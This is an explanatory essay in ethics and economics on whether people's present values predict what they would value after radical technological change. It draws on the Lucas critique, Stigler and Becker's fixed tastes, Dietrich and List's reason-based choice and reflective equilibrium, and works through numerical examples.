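# Do Present-Day Human Values Predict Which Values Would Stay Stable Under Radical Change?

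## The question and what would count as an answer

Whether present-day human values predict which values would stay stable under radical change is a question in ethics and metaethics (the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true). People acquired their present values, and researchers measured them, under a narrow range of conditions, with certain technologies, certain ways of earning a living, and bodies and minds much as they have been for millennia. The question is whether those values are evidence of what people would still care about, after reflection, if technology and ways of life changed drastically.

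Suppose an interviewer asks a nurse what she thinks of a life spent almost wholly in simulated worlds, and she answers that it would be worthless. Suppose too that two centuries later most people work, quarrel with their neighbours and bring up children in simulated worlds, and find nothing odd in it. The nurse's answer may tell us very little about these people, since she may have pictured someone alone in a dark room with a headset on, which is not how they live. But she may have been applying a standard that she applies to everything, that a life should be in touch with real things and real people, and her descendants might share that standard even if they apply it differently. The case resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", but the difficulty here is more in deciding what her verdict is evidence of than in deciding whether she is right.

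### Attitudes, preferences and values

The nurse's answer is an attitude, which is a person's favourable or unfavourable response to something, as reported or shown at a given time. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) describes the social psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that an attitude is a cluster of factual and evaluative beliefs about one object or situation. The nurse's cluster may include the factual belief that simulated worlds are lonely. If that belief is false, or becomes false, her attitude can collapse without any change in what she cares about.

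A person has a preference when she ranks one option above another, in words or by choosing. For example, she might turn down a place in a simulated world to keep her flat and her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, which makes them different from judgments about a single thing and from claims that one thing is objectively better than another. Preferences can also depend on factual beliefs. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well lose the preference if she stops believing that.

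A value is a lasting standard, such as fairness, security or pleasure, by which a person judges many things. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values is the most widely used in psychology, holds that values apply across specific actions and situations, and that this distinguishes them from attitudes and norms. The European Social Survey (2023) gives obedience and honesty as examples, since both may matter at work or school, in sport, business and politics, and with family, friends or strangers.

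Values transcend situations by definition, but this doesn't show that they would carry over to radically new conditions. Work, school, sport and politics are all situations of present life, so a standard that holds across them has been shown to hold only within that range. The measurements are narrower still. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define a change in a value as a change in the rating or ranking that a person gives it on a questionnaire. This is a sensible choice for research, but if someone rates honesty as very important for forty years, it will miss even a large change in what she counts as a lie.

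People value some things instrumentally, for what those things bring about, and others finally, for their own sake. Money is the usual example of something valued instrumentally, and freedom from pain of something valued finally. Philosophers have often called final value "intrinsic"; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" among the phrases they use for it. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish a thing's intrinsic value, which depends on its internal properties, from its final value, which is its value as an end. This distinction matters for simulated worlds. Someone might value a mountain for its own sake partly because of its age and history, which a simulated mountain would lack even if it matched every rock.

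If the nurse rejects simulated life because she thinks it makes people ill and lonely, her objection is instrumental. People who had made such a life healthy and sociable would have answered it without disagreeing with her about anything fundamental. If she values contact with the physical world for its own sake, she and they do disagree fundamentally. A survey that records only her verdict cannot show which reason she has.

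### Later, transplanted and reflected values

Even if we fully knew a person's present values, we might try to predict three different things from them. Later values are those people living after the change will in fact hold. Transplanted values are those a person alive today would hold after living under the new conditions. Reflected values are those a person alive today would endorse after getting full information and thinking carefully, including about the new conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes something close to reflected values in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he discusses the preferences he would have after thorough deliberation with "full pertinent information, in a calm mood". Philosophers call this imagined improvement in a person's information and thinking idealisation, and they disagree about how much of it to allow.

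The nurse's case shows how much these values can differ. Suppose the inhabitants of the simulated worlds think their lives are as good as any other. Suppose also that if the nurse moved there, after ten years she would enjoy the work and the company and no longer call the life worthless, but would never accept that children should grow up in it. Finally, suppose that if she instead stayed at home, learned everything there was to learn and heard the inhabitants out, she would calmly conclude, without any factual error, that they had lost something they could no longer miss. All three could be true at once. Her answer to the interviewer would then have predicted her reflected values rather well, her transplanted values in part, and the later values not at all.

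Migration is a rough model of transplanting. Steinert describes a study that followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who moved to Britain. Values in every group shifted to fit people's new lives, and the shift was largest among the migrants. But migrants grew up elsewhere, unlike people born after a change, and Poland and Britain are far more alike than a hospital ward and a simulated world.

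"Later values" could also mean either the values people privately hold or the standards their society enforces. A society can enforce a standard that few of its members privately accept, because each believes the others accept it. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's example of female genital cutting, which was widespread in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso although surveys there found little support for it. So a correct forecast of what people will privately approve of could still be a poor forecast of how they will treat one another.

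A forecast that people will hold certain values is also not a judgement that those values are good. People might become content with simulated lives and be wrong to be content, so van de Poel separates explaining a change in values from assessing whether it is progress or regress. Forecast and judgement are closest for reflected values, because some philosophers hold that what is good is simply what people would want under ideal conditions, but that view needs its own defence.

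### What "stable" and "radical" mean

A value may be stable over time, across conditions, or under reflection. Stability in one of these senses doesn't imply stability in another.

A village might keep its rules of inheritance for four hundred years because its conditions stay the same, then abandon them within a generation of the first factory. Values can also last because nobody examines them. Bardi and Goodwin cite the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson, who found that people often hold values as truisms, with little thought behind them, and that the importance they give a value tends to change when they have to spell out their reasons for it. Values stayed stable when people already had good arguments for them to hand.

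Reflection doesn't protect values from changes in circumstance either. A monk might have examined his vows so thoroughly that no argument could shake them, and still stop caring about them over ten years as a trader. Bardi and Goodwin propose that values can change this way automatically, as daily cues in new surroundings strengthen an alternative set of values until it dominates. Conversely, a craving for status might appear under all known conditions, yet most people might disown it if they thought about it. And if the appetite for new sensations declined with age in every society, it would be constant across conditions but would still change over each person's lifetime.

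On many accounts, reflection is complete when a person sees no need for further revision. The forum post *Values determined by "stopping" properties* points out that this condition constrains only where the process stops, so the process can drift very far from its starting point. A value could therefore be stable under reflection and bear no resemblance to anything the person values now.

A population's average values can stay constant over time even as its members' values change. If achievement comes to matter more to half of a group and less, by the same amount, to the other half, a survey that reports only the average will show no change.

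A change is radical to the degree that it takes people outside the conditions in which their values formed and researchers measured those values. A new medicine or medical device is a fairly mild change because it leaves most of life as it was. Mild changes can still change people's values, and van de Poel gives two examples. Many scholars credit the contraceptive pill with a change in sexual morality, though the size of its effect is open to dispute and van de Poel calls the effect "alleged". Mechanical ventilators, together with transplant medicine, led to the notion of brain death and to new norms for treating the dying.

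A larger change is the move from farming to industry, which altered work, family, settlement and law together. In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that the legal abolition of slavery followed the start of the industrial revolution, since machines removed some of the need for slave labour. In the most radical cases, the valuers themselves change. The forum post *the future of values* considers emulated minds, software copies of human brains, which would begin with human values. In a competitive world, however, others would have the motive and the means to alter those minds to make them more useful. The idea of transplanted values becomes harder to apply here, because it is unclear whether a heavily altered copy of the nurse would still be the nurse.

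The same event can be radical for one value and trivial for another. The contraceptive pill changed the circumstances surrounding chastity but had very little effect on those surrounding honesty in business. Hopster (2022) writes in *Future value change* that chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the West since the 1960s.

### What a prediction has to deliver

Present values can predict later ones without matching them. A present value V is evidence for a later value L if L is more probable given V than without it. For example, according to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's "scarcity hypothesis", which van de Poel summarises, nearly everyone values freedom and autonomy, but people who lack food or safety put those needs first. If that is right, a poor society's high ranking of material security is a reason to expect it to rank security lower once it grows rich.

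Some predictions are about how values change together. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed ones across from each other. Steinert reports that when one value becomes more important, its neighbours tend to as well, while its opposites tend to become less important. So a forecaster who can't tell whether security will matter more in a century could still predict that, if it does, tradition will probably matter more too and hedonism less. The evidence for this pattern comes from people in present-day conditions, so it is a strong guide for mild changes in those conditions but only a guess for the most radical ones.

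Writers who study future values often aim for less than prediction. Danaher wants to map the values that people could come to hold and to plan for several scenarios. He excludes only outlandish possibilities, such as a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, though even that exclusion is a weak prediction. Hopster adds a test for what belongs on the map. A possibility is realistic if background knowledge does not rule it out and something supports it, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent.

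How much a successful prediction is worth depends on whether it concerns which broad values people will hold, how they will rank them, or how they will apply them to new cases. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several changes that a forecast of broad values would miss. Car designers always cared about safety, but they first concentrated on drivers and passengers and only gradually gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, lawmakers changed what animal welfare required of a hen house, though Europeans may have valued animal welfare no more than before. Privacy once mainly meant having a room of one's own and now often means control over data. Someone in 1900 who predicted that people would still value privacy a century later would have been right, but would not have foreseen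 the arguments about databases.

The nurse's case has the same layers. The inhabitants of simulated worlds may value friendship and hate deceit as much as she does. But they may rank comfort above contact with the physical world, while she ranks contact higher. They may also consider someone they have met only in simulation a close friend, and she would not. Agreement is most likely at the broad level, but agreement there does the least to answer the question.

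Researchers disagree about whether even the list of broad values can change. In Schwartz's theory, all people share the same ten basic values, and only their relative importance can change. Hopster thinks history is more open-ended and cites sustainability, which people articulated clearly only in the last decades of the twentieth century and which does not seem to reduce to older goods such as health, beauty or knowledge. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define a value, since sustainability can be described as a new value or as an old concern for one's descendants applied to a new problem. Under either description, a forecaster in 1850 would have had trouble predicting it.

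Different people need different parts of the answer. Those who plan for distant generations, by burying nuclear waste for instance, need to know later values in some detail. Designers of lasting institutions need to know them too, but can hedge. Van Der Weij and colleagues advise engineers to prefer designs that remain good enough if later users rank or interpret values differently, and the same advice would serve people drafting a constitution. Philosophers who define the good by what people would want on reflection need to know reflected values. They would be hurt most if prediction failed, because if present values gave no evidence about reflected ones, they would have a definition of the good but no way to find out what meets it.

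## When a present preference can be carried over to new conditions

To get from the nurse's present answers to what she or her descendants would want in a simulated world, a forecaster needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. People's present preferences result from some underlying motive, combined with their beliefs and circumstances.
2. That motive stays the same under the new conditions.
3. The motive and the facts about the new conditions together determine what people will prefer there.

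A motive here is whatever moves a person to prefer one thing to another, such as a value or a bodily need. A motive is invariant if it stays the same when conditions change. An invariant motive can produce very different preferences in different conditions, so the argument can succeed even if people keep hardly any of their present preferences.

Suppose a woman living through a wartime shortage disapproves of anyone who throws bread away, because she is concerned for survival. If the badness of going hungry is 100 and her household has a 30 per cent chance of needing a given stale loaf, throwing it away carries an expected loss of 30. The trouble of keeping it is only 1, so she keeps it. Fifty years later the shops are full and the chance of needing the loaf is one in ten thousand. The expected loss is now 0.01, so she throws it away. She no longer disapproves of waste, though she thinks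 hunger would be just as bad as before. A forecaster would have been wrong to project her disapproval but right to project her concern for survival, and from that concern could also predict that the disapproval will return with the next shortage.

The argument is harder to make than the example suggests. She might have disapproved of wasting food because it insults the people who grew it, in which case she would still have disapproved when food was plentiful. The shortage might also have strengthened her concern for survival, which would then be weaker in grandchildren who have never been hungry. And the forecast depends on the figure of one in ten thousand, which nobody had during the war.

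The amount of invariance required also depends on what the argument is meant to predict. The motive has to last in one person through the move to new conditions if the argument is about transplanted values, and it has to reappear in people who never knew the old conditions if the argument is about later values.

### Fixed tastes and changing costs

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) defend a very strong form of invariance in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they look for the cause in prices or incomes rather than in tastes.

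They mean prices in a broad sense. In their model, a household combines the things it buys with time, skill and knowledge to produce what it ultimately wants, such as the appreciation of music. The cost of producing one more unit of this is its "shadow price", which is not a market price and differs from person to person.

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the taste may stay constant while the shadow price of enjoying music falls. If a novice needs four hours of listening to get what a practised listener gets from one, practice has cut the time needed by three quarters, and people usually consume more of something when its price falls. In their account, heroin has the opposite effect, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for later euphoria and so raises the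 shadow price of euphoria. If the user's demand for euphoria responds little to price, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though his tastes have not changed.

The nurse who comes to enjoy her work and company after ten years in a simulated world fits this pattern. She may have wanted good company all along and learned how to find it there. If so, her tastes would have predicted her later attitude well, even though her original answer did not.

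Almost any change in behaviour is compatible with fixed tastes if one may appeal to an unmeasured skill or cost. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask economists to judge it by how fruitful its explanations are. That is a reasonable way to choose a research strategy, but success in explaining past behaviour is weak evidence that tastes would stay fixed under unfamiliar conditions. Prediction also requires knowing the new shadow prices in advance, whereas the explanations of music and heroin start from behaviour that economists had already seen.

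The claim that tastes are the same for everyone is easier to test. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experimental study that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities and measured their risk attitudes, competitiveness and confidence. People's preferences differed considerably at any one time. Each person's tastes might still be fixed, but a forecaster could not apply one set of tastes to a whole population.

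### Relations that fail under a new policy

Economists also have a well-developed account of how such forecasts go wrong, known as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that a statistical relation fitted to past data may not hold after a government changes its policy. Such a relation results from decisions people made based on what they expected. A new policy changes what they expect, so it can change the relation too.

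One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Imagine sellers in many separate markets. When the price of a seller's goods rises, she can't immediately tell whether people want more of those goods or whether all prices are rising. She produces somewhat more in case demand has risen. For the whole economy, this gives

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

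where s measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Let s be 0.5 and let everyone expect inflation of 2 per cent. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend, and in a year with none it is 1 per cent below. An economist with decades of such data will find a steady relation in which each extra point of inflation goes with half a point more output. Suppose the government now aims for permanent inflation of 6 per cent, hoping for a permanent gain of 2 per cent in output. Once sellers expect 6 per cent, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6), which is zero.

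The response s can also change. In Lucas's model it equals β × τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices in one market relative to others, σ² is the variance of the general price level, and β reflects how far people can and will shift work and production between today and tomorrow. If β and both variances are 1, s is 0.5. If erratic policy raises σ² to 9, s falls to 0.1, because sellers have good reason to think that a higher price is just inflation.

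In the bread example, disapproval of waste corresponds to the fitted relation. While the shortage lasted, pollsters could have accurately predicted the next year's disapproval, but their accuracy would not have been evidence that the disapproval would continue after the shortage ended. Lucas similarly thinks that an economic model's success in short-term forecasting is no guide to its reliability under a new policy.

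The usual remedy is to build models on "deep parameters", features of the economy that a policy does not change. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) lists these as underlying tastes, technology and resource limits. This remedy works less well for radical change, which by definition may alter technology and resources, leaving only tastes. Lucas is cautious even about tastes. He expects β, which depends partly on tastes and partly on technical matters such as how well goods keep, to be reasonably stable among economies "at a similar level of development", a condition that a move from farming to industry already breaks.

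Lucas showed how relations can fail, but not how often they do. *The Lucas critique in practice* collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence to support the critique. One of its examples, the demand for money in Britain, passed a test of whether the relation stays constant when policy changes. Some surface relations are therefore more stable than the theory might suggest, and a forecaster should not assume that every present attitude will disappear. But these tests concern changes in economic policy, during which people kept much the same jobs, families and bodies. Historical cases in which values changed after livelihoods did are closer to the radical change considered here.

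### New options and new properties

Even if the motive is invariant, we still have to work out what the person will prefer among options she has never faced. The standard theory of choice offers little help, because it starts from a ranking of options and gives no way to place an option missing from it. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who work on the border of economics and philosophy, start instead from the properties that make options attractive or unattractive.

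*Where do preferences come from?* (2010) presents a model in which a person attends to only some of an option's properties at any time. She has a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers option x to option y exactly when this relation ranks the properties of x that currently motivate her above the properties of y that currently motivate her.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with cakes that vary in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. Suppose a person ranks the combinations in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness motivates her, that preference reverses, though her weighing relation stays the same. They also describe someone who used to choose rich food and, after suffering from gallstones, cares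 only whether food is healthy. For Dietrich and List, the weighing relation is the stable feature of a person, and preferences change as different properties become motivating.

The model therefore specifies precisely how a person's motives lead to new preferences. Suppose a baker invents a cake made from an unknown grain. If the cake is sweet and healthy and has no other property that matters to the person, she would rank it with other sweet and healthy cakes. If it also makes people mildly euphoric, and euphoria matters to her, her past choices among cakes don't determine how she would rank it.

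In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) describe a cautious forecaster who predicts a person's choices only when the new situation offers the same bundles of properties as one she has already observed. Her predictions will be accurate as long as the person's choices depend on properties in some consistent way across old and new situations.

A bolder forecaster ignores properties that don't motivate the person. If a shopper chooses fruit by size alone, she can predict his choice from a basket of unfamiliar fruit whose sizes match those in an earlier basket. This requires the stronger assumption that the same motivating properties and weights explain both the old choices and the new ones. The boldest forecaster also ignores differences in the surroundings that have never affected what motivates the person. She must also assume that nothing in the new surroundings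 would change what motivates him. Dietrich and List give the example of luxury goods. Someone who has watched a shopper only where there were no luxury goods can't know whether their presence would make him care about different things.

A preference extends to a new option if the option has no new motivating properties, the person weighs properties as before, and the new surroundings don't change which properties motivate them. Dietrich and List note that these assumptions are safer when the observed situations are numerous and representative of those to come. Researchers can observe more situations, but they can't draw a representative sample from a world that doesn't exist yet, and the more radical the change, the less representative present situations are likely to be.

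### Motives that present choices cannot tell apart

Even a complete record of someone's present choices may fit several motives. Dietrich and List prove that preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations of properties that the person has occasion to compare. Suppose that everyone the nurse has ever been close to has also been physically present. Her choices can then show how much she wants company of that kind. Simulated worlds would offer company without physical presence, but her present choices can't show how she would rank it, because none of her options has included it.

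In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which cup colour is the motivating property yields the same preference, and Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List have no informative account of what makes a property count as motivating. This is a practical problem for a forecaster, because the colour model predicts the person's choices correctly only until the cup colours change. Dietrich and List do hold that a psychologically unrealistic explanation is more likely to fail in new situations, because it fits the old choices by coincidence. But to judge whether an explanation is realistic, the forecaster needs psychological evidence as well as choices.

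Numbers show how large the resulting error can be. Let p be the amount of pleasure in a person's day, and suppose that under present conditions p never exceeds 10. Here are two ways in which she might value it:

- v1 = p
- v2 = min(p, 10), which means p or 10, whichever is smaller

The two valuations agree for every p up to 10. If p is 3, for example, both give 3. No choice between two present-day options can therefore distinguish them, and neither can a choice between gambles whose outcomes are all at most 10. A half chance of 2 and a half chance of 8, for instance, has an expected value of 5 on both valuations. Surveying more of these choices would not help, however many were included.

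Now suppose that a new technology makes p = 100 possible. The first valuation, v1, gives this a value of 100, and the second, v2, gives it 10. Suppose also that the person values friendship, f, and ranks lives by the sum of the values of the two goods. She can choose a life with p = 100 and f = 0 or one with p = 10 and f = 20. On v1 the totals are 100 and 30, so she chooses the first life, while on v2 they are 10 and 30, so she chooses the second. Other valuations also fit the data, including one that rises to 10 and then falls by a point for each further unit of pleasure, which would give p = 100 a value of minus 80.

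Economists often get around this by making assumptions about the shape of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two that allow them to infer many preferences from a few observations. If preferences are monotone, a person always prefers a larger bundle of the same goods. If they are homothetic, someone who is indifferent between two bundles remains indifferent when both are multiplied by the same number. Either assumption would rule out v2. Under v2 the person doesn't care whether p is 10 or 100, so her preferences aren't monotone. She is also indifferent between 10 units of pleasure alone and 10 units of friendship alone, but not when both amounts are raised to 100, so her preferences aren't homothetic either. Yet the present choices fit v2 perfectly, so they don't support the assumptions that exclude it.

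People get enough of many things, such as food and sleep, so a ceiling is plausible even though v1 is simpler. Learning why the person values pleasure would give better evidence. If she wants it mainly as relief from strain, a ceiling is likely, since there is only so much strain to relieve. Gradual change would help too. If p rose to 12, the valuations would give 12 and 10, and suitable choices could begin to show which one fits her, though they would not reveal a ceiling at 50.

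### Moral intuitions outside their usual range

Moral intuitions raise the same difficulty, because people learn them from a limited range of cases. The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this but argued that people could not do without such intuitions. In his 1978 lecture *Moral Conflicts*, he points out that people have to learn moral principles and apply them quickly in varied situations, so the principles must be fairly simple. He compares someone without them to a driver who has to decide afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

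Simple principles work when new situations resemble old ones in the respects that matter. But every new situation differs from the old ones somehow, and Hare argues that if the differences are relevant, the learned principles may no longer be appropriate. The strength of a feeling doesn't show whether a principle is still appropriate. For example, Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and feeling guilty about lying to the border guards, even though he is sure he ought to lie.

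Moral intuitions can also fail to arise where they are needed. The philosopher Dale Jamieson argues this in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (2006) with a series of stories about a bicycle. If Jack steals Jill's bicycle, the wrong is clear because an identifiable person has deliberately harmed another, nearby and at once. The wrong is less clear if many strangers, acting independently, each take one part of the bicycle, or if Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials that bicycle makers will need. In the last story, Jack and many people who don't know one another set off a chain of events that prevents a large number of future people, in another part of the world, from ever having bicycles. Some readers no longer see a moral problem at all, though some people have still harmed others. Jamieson thinks climate change has the structure of this last story, which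 helps to explain why it moves people so little. In his view, the mismatch exists because our values arose in sparsely populated societies with little technology, where most of the harm people did was local and easy to trace.

Jamieson's own argument relies on a good reply to this. He can see that something is wrong in the last story because he holds a general principle about harming others, and that principle applies to more cases than the ones people learn it from. A child who learns not to hurt her brother can later apply the lesson to strangers and to people not yet born.

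The reply must still explain how to choose between v1, "don't harm people", and v2, "don't harm people near you", since both fit the child's early lessons equally well. Widespread moral agreement today does not settle the choice if everyone who agrees has learned from similar cases. The reason a person accepts for the principle can settle it. If she thinks harm is wrong because of what it does to the victim, then distance is irrelevant, and she would need a further reason to limit the principle to people near her. Principles that come with a reason of this kind are therefore better candidates for carrying over to new conditions than bare verdicts about cases.

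Even a principle with a clear rationale may not carry over to new conditions, since it can depend on facts that nobody thought to mention because they had always been true. The rationale for "one adult, one vote" is political equality. If a person could make a thousand copies of herself before an election, that rationale alone would not settle whether the copies should get a thousand votes, share one or get none. People who had agreed completely about voting until then might disagree about the copies, and nobody could have predicted this from their earlier agreement.

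Hare proposes setting intuition aside in such cases and using what he calls critical thinking. One describes the situation without saying who occupies which position, then looks for a judgement one could accept in every situation of exactly that kind, whichever position one occupied. Hare argues that only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved will pass this test. According to the London Review of Books review of *Moral Thinking*, he derives the rules of this procedure entirely from the logic of moral concepts.

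If Hare is right, the method of moral thinking stays the same even when intuitions change. But doing the best for everyone involved requires knowing what is good or bad for them, and in a simulated world that may depend on what its inhabitants want. The method would need their preferences as an input, so we can't use it to predict them. It would help most in predicting reflected values, and only for people who would accept Hare's account of morality after careful thought.

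### When the two verdicts conflict

People have opinions about situations they have never been in, but these opinions may not predict what they would prefer in those situations. Consider a well-paid surgeon who says that if she were poor, she would save every spare penny, but who would in fact spend the money on small comforts. If her opinion rests on a mistake, such as the belief that she could still pay a financial adviser, correcting it might remove the conflict. But she may know what poverty is like and how she would behave in it, and still think now that she ought to save.

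Her present preference then poorly predicts what she would prefer in poverty. It is still a real preference about how her life should go, and she may hold it on reflection, whereas her preference in poverty would reflect transplanted values.

Neither verdict is obviously her real preference. The one she would give in poverty is not a preference she has now, and she may never have it. It may also depend on how she became poor, since illness, heavy drinking and a failed business could each leave her wanting different things. If so, there is no single answer to what she would want if she were poor. A planner who promised to honour whatever she came to want could even steer her towards a preference that was easy to satisfy. But if the planner held her to her present verdict, she might spend years in poverty resenting a rule based on what she wanted before she was poor.

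Dietrich and List's model allows for a milder interpretation, in which the surgeon has the same weighing relation throughout, but security motivates her now and immediate relief would motivate her in poverty. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), they argue that experience can change preferences in this way without giving the person any new information. Someone who knew her weighing relation and what poverty would make her attend to could then predict both verdicts. This wouldn't show that either verdict is the right one to act on, because that depends on which properties she ought to care about.

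When our judgments about a situation conflict severely, it may be wiser to avoid the situation than to decide which judgment counts. Someone who can't tell whether an imperfect copy of her mind would still be her has a reason not to replace herself with one. A situation can be remote from present life and still be fairly easy to judge, as a settlement on Mars with familiar laws and families would be. A society of willing slaves would be hard to judge even if it were next door. But only people who still have a choice can avoid such a society, and their avoiding it leaves open what people born into it would prefer.

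### Preferences that people construct when asked

Psychologists have found that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it, so the settled preference assumed so far may not exist. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet gave a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had already had a fixed ranking of the bets, their choices and prices should have matched it.

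Dietrich and List discuss related experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants reversed their choices between the same two options after a slight change in the description, although the experimenters took care to keep the information the same. They also note that whether people have to opt in or opt out of an insurance scheme can matter a great deal. The psychologists Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Tversky proposed that people facing a difficult choice often "seek and construct reasons" to resolve the conflict and justify what they do.

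Dietrich and List think stable weights could explain some of these reversals, because each description draws attention to different properties. Schwarz has some doubts. For two descriptions of one option to differ in their motivating properties, the model has to count differences in wording as differences in properties, and then even a full account of the outcome may not settle which properties it has. A person's answers could be used to test whether she has stable weights or is improvising. If her weights are stable, she should give much the same answer whenever she meets the same description, and her answers to some descriptions should help predict her answers to others. If she is improvising, her answers should shift with incidental features of the occasion, and such predictions should often fail.

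Evidence that preferences are constructed casts less doubt on broad values than on exact rankings. Everyone who gave inconsistent answers about the bets presumably wanted more money rather than less, but many of them had no settled view of how large a prize they would give up for a better chance of winning. Someone can likewise care about both comfort and independence all her life without ever deciding how much of one she would give up for the other. New technology makes forecasting harder because it often forces people to make trade-offs they have never had to consider, where they are least likely to have an answer ready.

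The nurse may never have thought about simulated worlds before the interviewer asked about them. If she formed her opinion on the spot, a different wording might have led her to a different one, and she would have no prior preference about simulated life to carry over. She would still have based her answer on something, such as her dislike of loneliness or her respect for honesty. To find out which, the interviewer would have to describe the same life in several ways and see which objections she kept raising.

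## What it means for a value to survive reflection

To predict the nurse's reflected values, the interviewer would also need to know which objections she would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. That depends on what counts as thinking something through, a question philosophers have addressed most directly in theories that define a person's good as what an improved version of that person would want.

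### The improved self as adviser

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick suggested that if we explain "good" in terms of desire, we should ask what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, places Sidgwick in a long line of theorists who appeal to the desires of an improved version of a person, but differ in how they improve her. Richard Brandt's improved person has the desires that remain after she has repeatedly and vividly confronted them with the relevant facts. David Lewis requires only that she can imagine each option with complete accuracy, so she need not know every truth. Michael Smith adds that she has tried to make her desires into a system she can justify as a whole.

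Peter Railton asks what the improved person would want her actual self to want. A forum post co-written by crazy88 illustrates why this extra step matters. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts. His fully informed self already knows and has no desire to look it up, but would want his uninformed self to do so. Railton's version comes to this:

Something is good for a person if and only if, and because, she would want her actual self to want it if she were fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error.

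In Bernard Williams's well-known example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is gin, but it is petrol. His improved self, who knows what is in the glass and what petrol does to people, would want him to put it down. On Railton's view, that wish is what makes putting it down good for him and drinking it bad for him, even though he wants to drink it. His good consists in what his improved self would want for him, so the improved self isn't judging the drink by some other standard.

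This correction leaves the man's final values unchanged, because he wanted a pleasant drink and no harm all along. The nurse's case would be just as simple if she objected to simulated worlds only because she thought their inhabitants sit alone in dark rooms. But information can also change what people want for its own sake. A campaigner might learn that she took up her cause mainly to impress a friend, and stop caring about it, even though she had been right about every fact about the cause itself. In her case, no fixed motive carries over from the uninformed person to the informed one, so the theory has to establish which changes count as improvements.

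### Adjusting judgements and principles

A fully informed person may still have convictions that conflict. The usual method for resolving such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made central to moral philosophy. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) describes a simple version. A person starts with her moral judgements, filters out the unreliable ones and proposes principles that explain the rest. Whenever a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she reaches equilibrium when no further revision is needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted to start from judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer.

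The order in which a person makes these adjustments can affect which values she ends up with. Suppose the nurse thinks about a wife whose husband and friends despise her but feign affection so well that she dies without knowing. The nurse judges that the deception made the wife's life worse. The nurse also thinks about a patient with dementia who is comforted by believing that her husband is at work, when he died years ago. The nurse judges that this false belief makes the patient's life no worse.

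Each of two principles explains one verdict and contradicts the other. The principle that falsehood always makes a life worse explains the verdict on the wife, and the principle that only how a life feels matters explains the verdict on the patient. Suppose the nurse's confidence is 2 in each verdict and 3 in each principle, and that she resolves every conflict by giving up whichever she is less confident in.

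If she thinks about the wife first, she accepts that verdict and then the principle about falsehood, which explains it. Her verdict on the patient now conflicts with the principle, and she gives it up because her confidence in it is 2, compared with 3 for the principle. She then rejects the principle about feelings because it conflicts with the verdict and principle she has already accepted, which have a combined confidence of 5. If she starts with the patient, the same steps lead her to accept the principle about feelings and give up her verdict on the wife. Both results are stable, and each keeps 5 of the 10 units of confidence she began with. She would condemn a pleasant life full of illusions if she reached the first result, but not if she reached the second.

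She could compare whole packages of beliefs instead of settling one conflict at a time, but here the packages tie. If her confidence in the principle about feelings were 3.5, comparing packages would favour it whichever case came first, whereas the result of settling conflicts one at a time would still depend on where she started. She would therefore need a reason to choose one method over the other. She might also find a better principle, for instance that deception harms people only while they could still act on the truth, which would let her keep both verdicts.

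Rawls's preferred version, wide reflective equilibrium, requires her to look for such principles and all the relevant arguments and background theories. He doubted that anyone could complete the search. He also accepted that one person might have several equilibria and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, note that hardly anyone had tried to state the method formally. Most appeals to it therefore leave open the choices that mattered in the nurse's case.

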